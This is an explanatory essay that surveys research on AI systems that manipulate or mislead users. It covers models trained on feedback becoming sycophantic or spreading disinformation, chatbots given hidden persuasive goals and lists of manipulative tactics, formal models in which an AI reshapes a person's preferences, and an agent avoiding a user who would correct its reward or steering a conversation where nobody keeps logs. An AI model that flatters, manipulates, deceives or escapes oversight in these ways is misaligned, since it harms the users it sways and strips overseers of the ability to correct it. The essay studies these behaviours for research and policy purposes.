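These conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a method such as MONA, which removes incentives to plan ahead, would have little effect on most of them. The main weakness of the evidence is the simulated users, which Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how common such users are.

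Training models to compete for an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation rose even though the researchers had told the models to remain truthful.

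### When the model can't tell who is vulnerable

Williams and colleagues' model could learn something about each user from the conversation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the model can't easily tell what users want. They trained a small Alibaba model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, and varied the share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

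Before training, the model told about 34% of at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. This rate rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who sought validation, and did not rise when none did. Asking for honesty made little difference. The rate rose by 11 percentage points among at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 among those who made no request. The model could distinguish people who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before training, but it was more likely to side with posters whether or not they were at fault.

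When users' goals were stated during training, the model mostly behaved as Williams and colleagues had found. It sided with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. So the same kind of reward can produce a model that favors particular users or one that lowers its standards for everyone. A measure of unequal treatment would miss the second, and the usual tests for sycophancy missed it too. Neither result shows that anyone's beliefs changed, since agreeing with people may please them without changing what they believe. But people who ask whether they were wrong lose a chance to find out when the model sides with them regardless.

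Evidence from real users is scarcer and milder. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, apparently because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. It sometimes said goodbye when the user wasn't leaving. This trick is fairly harmless, but it shows that a model can learn to exploit the habits of real people as well as simulated ones.

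In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to talk to models without knowing which was which. Some of the models had been trained on ratings that these people and others had given two years earlier. On scales from 1 to 10, that training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and attempts to build a relationship with the user by 0.63. People preferred the trained models and gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations, even after the researchers controlled for length and other traits.

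Kirk and colleagues then repeated the study with a language model playing each participant. The simulated participants ranked the models much as the real ones did overall, but predicted individuals' preferences poorly. Shown a person's actual conversations with four models, the simulation picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing. People's own ratings agreed with their first choice 69% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to show which behaviours a reward encourages, but they are a weak guide to which real people would be vulnerable to those behaviours.

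## Whether the history can be made part of the state

When an AI can change what people approve of, their ratings don't determine whose opinion should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

Researchers who train an AI by reward usually describe its situation as a *Markov decision process*. The world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the next state depends only on s, a and chance. A fixed reward function R gives each step a number, and the AI tries to maximise the expected total. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates the AI's behaviour. Each value of θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well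 as s.

Each version of the person can evaluate any step, including one the AI takes while the person is in a different frame of mind. This is realistic because most people, when sober, have firm views about what their friends should let them do when drunk.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist ("influenced Bob"). If it does nothing, he goes back to being "natural Bob". The two versions rate the AI's choices differently:

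| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI to leave him alone even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the theories even if he stops believing them. No policy is best by both sets of ratings, which Carroll and colleagues call *normative ambiguity*.

One way to score the AI is to use Bob's current view at each step. Recommenders that maximize total engagement do roughly this, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. If the AI shows Bob conspiracy theories at every one of H steps, natural Bob rates the first step at −100 and influenced Bob rates each of the others at 100. The total is

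−100 + 100(H − 1)

compared with 10H for doing nothing.

| Number of steps | Total if the AI always influences Bob | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the horizon is three steps or longer, the AI scores higher by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which the AI can change a person only once, and permanently. If the changed person's long-run average rating would be higher than any rating the unchanged person would give, this scoring method favours the change when the horizon is long enough.

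Natural Bob could have objected more strongly. If he had rated the first step at −1,000, the total would favor influencing him only from the thirteenth step. But influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and natural Bob could lower his again, without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting. Adding the ratings together also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 from the other, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense.

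### Whose evaluation counts

Scoring each step by the person's current view is called *real-time reward*, one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The third column of the table applies when Bob starts out natural and there are at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What the AI does to Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Influences him | Rewards making people easier to please |
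| Final reward | The person at the end, who judges every step | Influences him | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock people into their first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still push people off it |
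| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their views would naturally develop | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current person, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer chooses | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
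| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

*Final reward* is the closest of these to an end-state test. If the AI shows Bob a single conspiracy video and stops, influenced Bob rates that step at 100. If it does nothing, natural Bob rates the step at 10. The AI therefore gets a higher reward for influencing him even when there is only one step. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback may resemble this objective, because annotators compare answers after reading them. Flattery or a confident tone can then lead annotators to prefer an answer.

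They also describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained for her future satisfaction learns that it is easier to soothe her worries about her health than to keep encouraging her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

Unlike a questionnaire at the end, final reward scores everything that happened along the way. But influenced Bob could read a complete log of what the AI did to him and still give that history the highest score. Including the history in a measure is not enough if the evaluator is a product of that history. Christman's test has the same weakness in Beth's case.

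The timing of the final evaluation can also distort the result. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. Under final reward, the best policy for his AI assistant is to push him to write until the last step and then stop pushing. His ambition returns when he stops writing, and he looks back with approval on a period he disliked while living it.

*Initial reward* protects natural Bob, but only because the designers learned his preferences at a good moment. If they had learned them after he became a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him that way, and would turn him back if he recovered by himself. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking him again every few months might not help, because influenced Bob would say that he wants to stay as he is. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* adds that an assistant that holds users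 strongly to their past preferences becomes less suitable as the world changes.

Ignoring a person's later preferences doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave that person alone either. By the ambitious Derek's standards, the AI should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he would then rate each step at −10. The natural shifts reward, which resembles a path-specific objective, gives the same result because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the AI.

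### When every version has to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed *ParetoUD* to allow influence only when it is clearly an improvement. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Here π₀ is the inaction policy, and EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the version of the person with cognitive state θ. Every version the person could become must therefore find the policy at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

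Every time the AI shows Bob a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's rating for that step falls from 10 to −100, so no policy that influences him passes. Influenced Bob rates inaction at −100 for every step, the lowest rating he gives anything, but he can't veto it. The objective therefore favours whichever version of Bob wants the AI to do nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes the test and would often be the only recommendation in practice. Carroll and colleagues agree that the objective is very cautious, and suggest that if no action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

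An AI's method can also be unacceptable even when all the versions of a person agree on the result. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, because he always falls one short of his target. ParetoUD allows an AI to make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers this to being left alone, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess. The AI could instead have pointed out that Charlie always falls one short and suggested that he aim higher. ParetoUD counts the anxiety against the AI only to the extent that it lowers Charlie's ratings.

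Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the related limitation that a person in their model rates what the AI does in each state of the world, but can't directly rate being changed from one version of themselves into another. They suggest allowing such ratings, so that Charlie could say he is willing to have a higher target but not to be scared into it.

### Bob and Diana

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energizes her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she rates the AI doing nothing at 10 and nudging her at −100. When she is energized, she rates the AI doing nothing at −100 and nudging her at 100, and she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

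These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions have the same effects in the model. Yet many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. If they are right, no objective that relies only on the mathematical structure can be right about both, because it has to treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if a correct behaviour exists, it may not be identifiable from the model.

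They assume these opposite verdicts for the sake of argument. They also note that nudging Diana could be paternalistic, and they rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable. But the argument doesn't depend on her example. Anyone who thinks an AI may sometimes override a passing mood, but may not turn an unwilling person into a conspiracy theorist, can construct a similar pair of cases.

The pair gives less support to a historical test than it might seem to. Influenced Bob probably believes many false things, while energized Diana has had some exercise. A defender of end-state tests could add the accuracy of a person's beliefs and their health to the model, and the two cases would no longer look the same. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but reply that including everything relevant and learning it from people would be very hard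 in practice. A social media feed, for example, can influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and its designers can't work out a separate objective for every case.

Some of the missing facts may be about the past. Suppose Diana signed up for the trainer last week and told it to ignore her protests when she was tired. The nudge follows her own instructions. It would be harder to defend if her employer had signed her up without asking her, even if she gave the same ratings. But Diana presumably remembers who signed her up, so a thorough enough description of her present state of mind would include this difference too.

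In other cases, nothing in the present shows how the belief came about. Suppose Bob's theory that the local water company hid a leak is true. In one version, the AI convinces him with a genuine internal memo. In the other, it can't find the memo, so it forges one. At first an investigator could tell the two Bobs apart by checking whether the memo was genuine, but that would mean finding out where it came from. A year later, Bob has forgotten how he learned about the leak, and no copy of either memo survives. His belief is accurate and equally confident in both versions, so the two Bobs, like Suzie Instant and Suzie Normal, are in the same present state despite their different pasts.

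Even if the two Bobs are now equally autonomous, the AI deceived only one of them, and no description of their present condition would reveal which one. So a measure of manipulation needs some information about the past.

### Storing the past

That information can still be included in the model's state. Let ξ be everything that happens in the model, in order, including the states of the world, the person's cognitive states and the AI's actions. Let U(ξ) be any way of scoring it. Carroll and colleagues prove that there is always an ordinary Markov decision process, with a single fixed reward function, whose best policies are exactly those that are best according to U.

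The proof redefines the state at step t as the complete record so far:

(s₀, θ₀, a₀, s₁, θ₁, a₁, …, sₜ, θₜ)

The AI receives no reward until the end, when it receives U(ξ). By then, the state contains everything needed to calculate U, so the reward depends only on that state and the AI's last action.

Complete records soon become unmanageable. With two possible actions at each step, Bob has more than a billion possible histories after thirty steps. But most objectives need much less information. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2012) describes a technique from the 1990s that adds just enough information to each state so that the reward no longer depends on history. To penalize the AI for ever having shown Bob a forged document, the state needs one extra entry, which changes from 0 to 1 at the first forgery and stays there.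 A penalty on displacement needs only the person's starting score. A penalty on path length needs no stored history, because each change can be penalized as it happens.

The same calculation can therefore serve as an end-state test or a historical test, depending on what the state contains. The two Bobs get the same result if the state contains only their beliefs and preferences, but different results if it also has an entry for forgery. So choosing a mathematical framework doesn't settle the disagreement about how to measure manipulation, which is over which facts to record and who should evaluate them.

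The theorem doesn't settle the philosophical dispute about autonomy, because "state" means different things in the two debates. Frankfurt's claim is about a person's psychology, and an entry in a database is not part of Bob's psychology. Someone could store every detail of Beth's brainwashing and still believe that none of it affects whether she governs herself now.

Storing the person's current cognitive state, θ, isn't enough either. To avoid the problem of changing preferences, a designer could treat θ as one more feature of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this either amounts to real-time reward, with all its problems, or doesn't settle which version of the person should judge each step.

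Even a complete record can omit relevant facts. If the model has only one action called "show Bob a memo", the record is the same whether or not the memo was genuine. The record also doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward use as their point of comparison. To estimate that, researchers need a control group or a good model of how people like Bob change.

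### Choosing the facts

*Moral Change or Noise?* gives the practical example of a developer training an AI on people's moral judgments, which can change over time. The developer can use people's earlier answers, their later ones or some combination. The later answers are probably better if people changed their minds after more thought, but the earlier ones may be better if people had stopped considering all the information. The developer therefore has to record why the answers changed as well as the answers themselves.

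Sharma and colleagues faced a similar choice when they wrote instructions for finding conversations in which Claude distorted a user's values. A change doesn't count as distortion if Claude helped the user express values they already held, or corrected a factual mistake and the user's values changed as a result. The distortion must also be attributable to the AI's influence in that conversation. Because these rules depend on how the change came about, they make the measure partly historical. A transcript is a good record of whether Claude corrected a mistake, but a poorer record of what the user valued before the conversation.

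Some recent proposals define objectives over whole sequences of events. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, describes a framework by Klassen and colleagues that evaluates how satisfied different parties are over time and allows requirements that depend on the past. For example, an assistant that manages a shared car can't determine whose turn it is from today's requests alone, but a record of who had the car last is enough.

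Kanwal and Tran record more about the person than Carroll and colleagues do. They separate preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. Their *inner coherence* constraint limits the total conflict between these layers over time. For example, someone who works long hours to support her family may find that the work damages her family life. An AI could reduce this conflict by helping her work less or by making her care less about her family, and the constraint alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Beth's brainwashing would also do well on this constraint, because it removed every value that competed with her work.

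Their reflective endorsement constraint relies on the person's final preferences, so it shares the main weakness of final reward. But a policy has to satisfy the other constraints too. The one on factual errors would probably rule out showing Bob false conspiracy theories without ruling out Diana's nudge. Another requires an AI that is unsure what people want to preserve their future options, including their ability to revise their beliefs and preferences. An AI that followed it would avoid turning Bob into someone who refused to look at contrary evidence.

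Kanwal and Tran also separate the AI's action from the way the system presents it, because designers and institutions control the presentation. Recording the two separately would help an investigator decide whether a change came from the AI's training or the company's interface. They don't claim that their constraints are the only correct ones, and they let others choose the limits and the baseline.

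### Records that the AI can change

The proof assumes that the record is accurate and that the AI can't edit it. Real records are less reliable, and the person's own memory may be among the worst. *From Primary to Presidency* followed 602 US citizens through the 2016 presidential election, asking about their attitudes at three points. People who had changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their earlier attitude as closer to their current one than it had been. Most were unaware of this and rejected the idea that it could have happened to them. If Bob has the same bias, he may say he always had doubts about the water company. An investigator who believed him might conclude that the AI had only helped him express a view he already held.

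An AI can make a person's memory worse. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), witnesses questioned by a chatbot that asked misleading questions and reinforced their answers formed nearly three times as many immediate false memories as a control group, and about 1.7 times as many as people who took a survey with misleading questions. A week later, 36.8% of the responses in the chatbot group still reflected false memories. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. A misleading chatbot led to significantly more false recollections than a misleading summary.

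People are also bad at noticing influence as it happens. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* tested an assistant that suggested slanted ways to complete sentences in short essays. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, participants who saw the suggestions moved almost half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale. This group included people who had accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. A log would therefore have to include the suggestions people ignored, because a log of only the text they accepted would miss some of the influence. Asking them whether the assistant was biased would also miss some of it.

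*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) describes a further difficulty. A long relationship with an AI system can change both what a person wants and how they perceive the AI. Someone attached to a companion chatbot may therefore come to want more of its company and judge its behaviour more generously, and a record of their ratings wouldn't separate the two effects.

If the AI's reward depends on a record, the AI may also have an incentive to change the record. *REALab* (2020) points out that standard models of training assume the AI can't influence its feedback, although the process that produces the feedback is part of the same world as the AI. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that collects rocks and diamonds. Its reward function wrongly favours rocks, but the user corrects this if the agent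 passes by, so the agent may get more reward by avoiding the user. As with Bob and Diana, the decision process alone doesn't determine whether this counts as tampering, because that depends on what the designers intended.

An AI could avoid leaving evidence in the same way, for example by persuading Bob to continue a conversation somewhere that nobody logs. The safest records are therefore ones that somebody else collects before the AI has contact with the person and keeps where the AI can't reach them. Showing people even these records of their earlier views can influence them, though. In *Belief Change and Memory for Previous Beliefs*, people who were reminded of their previous beliefs before reporting their current ones showed less change, perhaps because they wanted to seem consistent. An investigator who wants to know how much Bob's views have changed should ask what he thinks now before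 showing him what he used to think.

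## Measuring methods and effects in studies with people

Researchers who run experiments can collect some of these records. They can survey people before and after a conversation with an AI system, offer them choices that cost money, and keep the transcript. The surveys and choices show whether a person's beliefs or behaviour changed, and the transcript shows which methods the system used. These records don't show directly whether someone weighed an argument or gave in to pressure, but researchers can use the effects in an end-state test and the methods in a historical one.

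Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected their data in nine experiments with 10,101 people. They distinguish a system's *propensity* (how often it uses manipulative methods) from its *efficacy* (how much it changes what people believe or do).

### Google DeepMind's experiments

The participants included 3,749 people in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. Each dealt with one of three subjects. In public policy, they considered a national proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements. Everyone marked their position on a scale from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end.

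In between, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions:

- **Non-AI baseline:** participants read a set of flip cards that mostly favoured one option.
- **Non-explicit steering:** participants talked to Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. Its instructions did not mention manipulative methods, and they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.
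- **Explicit steering:** the model had the same kind of hidden goal, and its instructions told it to use specific manipulative methods.

To measure efficacy, the researchers looked first at beliefs. People who started out on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot counted as persuaded if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Everyone else counted as persuaded if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80. Among people who started out on the opposite side, these are the shares who crossed over:

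| | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In public policy and finance, both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, and the small differences between the two versions could be due to chance. In health, only the version with explicit instructions to manipulate did better than the cards.

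The researchers also measured behaviour. Participants in the policy experiments could sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus. About 40% agreed to sign after explicit steering, 39% after non-explicit steering and 34% after reading the cards, but donations did not differ reliably. In finance, 62%, 60% and 52% respectively staked a bonus on the investment strategy they had chosen. In health, the chatbot did not reliably change whether people gave up part of their bonus to try a supplement or asked to see an adviser.

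These comparisons depend on the baseline. The cards were also one-sided, so the results show how much more persuasive a one-sided chatbot was than one-sided reading, not how far it moved people who would otherwise have read nothing. The health cards, which looked like focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive, which may be one reason the chatbot seemed weakest on health. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US.

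To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every chatbot reply in the policy experiments for eight *manipulative cues*:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning an outside group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

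### More manipulation without more persuasion

In the policy experiments, the share of replies with a manipulative cue more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate. But the share of people who changed sides rose by only about three percentage points, which may be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy.

One possible reason is that a single cue has as much effect as several. Each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues fell at random among five replies, about 37% of conversations under non-explicit steering would contain at least one, compared with about 84% under explicit steering. That difference is still large, but proportionally smaller than the one between individual replies. Another possibility is that most of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments, which both versions could use.

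The results for individual cues were mixed. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the chatbot maligned a group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. No cue had a significant association with behaviour. These are correlations, because the researchers did not assign cues at random. A chatbot might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting it, and guilt would then appear to make people less likely to change their beliefs even if it had no effect.

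The finding leaves open the possibility that manipulative methods sometimes work. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. In health, the explicit instructions made the chatbot more persuasive. In finance, they made it better at strengthening preferences people already had. Among people who were neutral or already leaned its way, 49% became much more committed under the explicit instructions, compared with 42% under non-explicit steering and 17% with the cards. So a count of cues is a poor way to estimate effects, but the cues may still have done harm.

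Measuring only efficacy would have made the two policy chatbots look about equally manipulative, although one used manipulative methods far more often. It would also have made manipulation look worst in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have done well there because a conversation helped people engage with the technical details of the funds. If so, some of its high score reflects learning. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason.

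Measuring only propensity would have shown the difference in methods but not how many people changed their minds. That number matters for deciding which systems to worry about most, but less for deciding whether a system treated people badly, because, as with Irving and Tonya's diary, an attempt can be wrong even if it fails. Counting cues also has a practical advantage, since a developer can do it before releasing a model.

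Participants' opinions of the chatbot would have been of little help in telling explicit from non-explicit steering. In the policy experiments, they rated its helpfulness 4.24 out of 5 on average under explicit steering and 4.25 under non-explicit steering. They found the explicitly steered version slightly less balanced, at 3.50 compared with 3.70.

The count of cues has its own weaknesses. The model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but agreed with human readers on only 57% of a set of harder ones. The experts' judgments matched the model's only slightly better than chance, and matched those of non-experts no better than chance. People can evidently disagree about whether a warning is an appeal to fear or just a warning. The list also has no separate entry for false statements of fact, so an invented statistic would count if it exaggerated a danger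 but might not if it made a policy look cheaper.

Propensity also depends on who takes part in the conversation. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models simulating users, cues appeared in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated users could therefore get a misleading figure even for the chatbot's own behaviour.

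### Hidden goals in everyday advice

Google DeepMind's experiments varied the chatbot's methods. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) also varied whether the chatbot's hidden goal was good or bad for the user. The study, known as PUPPET, had 1,035 participants in the US and the UK. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges.

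The chatbot had a hidden incentive in four of the six conditions. Two used a harmful incentive, such as making a lonely user more dependent on the chatbot, and two used a *prosocial* one, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. In each pair, one version received a profile of the participant's personality, moral values and goals, and the other was told to keep its replies general. In the remaining two conditions, the chatbot had no hidden incentive and gave balanced advice, with the profile in one and without it in the other.

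The harmful and prosocial chatbots had the same instructions except for the incentive. Before each reply, the software offered the chatbot three randomly chosen tactics, such as flattery, guilt or an appeal to authority, and it could use one or none. A prosocial chatbot could therefore make people feel guilty in order to help them. Under a historical test based only on methods, it might be just as manipulative as the harmful one.

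Participants rated a statement related to their question from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Across all six conditions, their ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points. This average includes people who received balanced advice and the ordinary variation in people's answers, so it does not measure how well manipulation worked. Some people's ratings changed a lot, but the median change was close to zero. A smaller repeat of the study with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 participants produced almost the same average change, 15.8 points.

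The direction of the change was more informative. People whose chatbot had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the belief it favoured. This is good evidence that the incentive affected the group, but it is not enough to tell which individuals had the harmful chatbot. If an investigator compared equal numbers of people with and without a harmful chatbot, twice the odds would mean that at most two-thirds of those who moved in the harmful direction had used one.

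The investigator would also need to know in advance which direction of belief change was harmful, and could not learn this from the statements alone. One statement was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, and another was that AI tools in education can benefit learning. A person could come to agree with either for good reasons. So even if beliefs changed a lot, the investigator could not identify the harmful condition without knowing what the chatbot was trying to do.

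Shen and colleagues also tested whether existing automated methods for detecting manipulation could predict how much people's beliefs had changed. Of nine scores, only a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match). This fits Akbulut and colleagues' finding, although the detectors were designed to recognize manipulative language and may still do that well.

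Language models did somewhat better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The highest correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.46, but that model's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for predicting that nobody would change. Giving the models people's profiles did not consistently help. For now, developers have to ask people about their beliefs to find out how a chatbot affects them.

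### Changing one ingredient at a time

A method's effect also depends on whether people notice it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 participants seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics as they appeared and explained the incentive they might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the beliefs of participants who saw no labels.

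Measured by efficacy, the chatbot would seem much safer with the labels than without them, although its objective had not changed. Efficacy is therefore a good measure of how well an interface protects people but a poor measure of how the chatbot behaves. However, every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the comparison does not show whether the labels would also make people reject honest advice.

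*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, uses a similar approach to find out why people change their minds. In the basic version, an AI uses reasons and evidence to argue against a belief the participant holds. The researchers then change one feature at a time. In one variation, participants learn beforehand that the AI will try to persuade them. Comparing how much beliefs change in the two versions shows whether concealing the AI's aim was part of what made it persuasive.

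The study also varies when people rate their belief. Explaining a belief can make someone notice gaps in their understanding, so they may rate it differently afterward. Part of the conversation's apparent effect could therefore come from the order of the questions. A control group that answers the same questions in the same order helps separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of the order.

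### The European Union's prohibition

The EU's AI Act combines a test of methods with a test of effects. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits certain manipulative AI systems, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out its current wording. A system falls under the prohibition only if it meets several conditions together:

| Element | What the article requires | What an investigator would look at |
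|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones | The system's messages and design |
| Objective or effect | The aim or the result is to materially distort people's behaviour | Instructions and training, or changes in behaviour |
| Distortion | The system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes one they would not otherwise have made | What people knew, and what similar people did without the system |
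| Harm | The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | The consequences |

The technique requirement makes this partly a test of how behaviour was changed, since an AI that changes people's behaviour with accurate evidence does not meet the first condition, however large its effect. It is also partly an end-state test, because the article does not cover a manipulative system that is unlikely to harm anyone significantly. Judging whether behaviour was distorted also requires a baseline to compare it with.

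The wording is less clear about failed attempts. The phrase "objective, or the effect" suggests that a manipulative aim could be enough. But the article then refers to causing people to make a decision, which seems to require that somebody made one. The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply to a chatbot that learned to flatter people because flattery won approval, if nobody intended that.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

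Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but did not change its wording on manipulation. They added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on sexual images of people who have not consented and one on child sexual abuse material. The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The prohibition on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025.

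The European Commission published guidelines on the prohibitions two days after that date. They are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes, but they show how the Commission interprets the law. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, scale, duration and reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected, among other things. Cumulative effects also count, which could matter for a companion chatbot that does a little harm in each of many conversations.

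Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the guidelines as calling personalised advertising "not inherently manipulative", provided that it doesn't use prohibited techniques or exploit vulnerabilities. In PUPPET's terms, giving a chatbot a user's profile would not count as manipulation in itself, but using the profile to find out what makes that user feel guilty might.

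The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identifies the underlying goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. If so, the harm requirement in Article 5(1)(a) leaves part of that goal to other laws. Irving's lie kept Tonya away from an abusive partner. It interfered with her decision but may have left her better off, so an AI that told the same lie would probably not violate the article.

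Laboratory studies can provide evidence about the first three elements more easily than about harm. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes because, as they point out, it would be unethical to cause participants serious harm. A chatbot that persuades someone to risk a one-dollar bonus has not caused significant harm, and the experiment can't show whether it would be as persuasive about someone's savings.

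### A developer's threshold

Google DeepMind uses a different standard to decide when a model needs extra precautions. It introduced a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025), meaning a level of ability at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without safeguards. Under the current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches this level if its manipulative capabilities are enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if the likely result is additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

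The threshold is mainly about efficacy. The word "manipulative" refers to method, but the rest concerns how much a model could change people and how much harm would follow. This is reasonable for a framework that treats manipulation as a form of misuse. Someone running a propaganda campaign can instruct a model to manipulate people, so a low rate of manipulation without instructions is not very reassuring.

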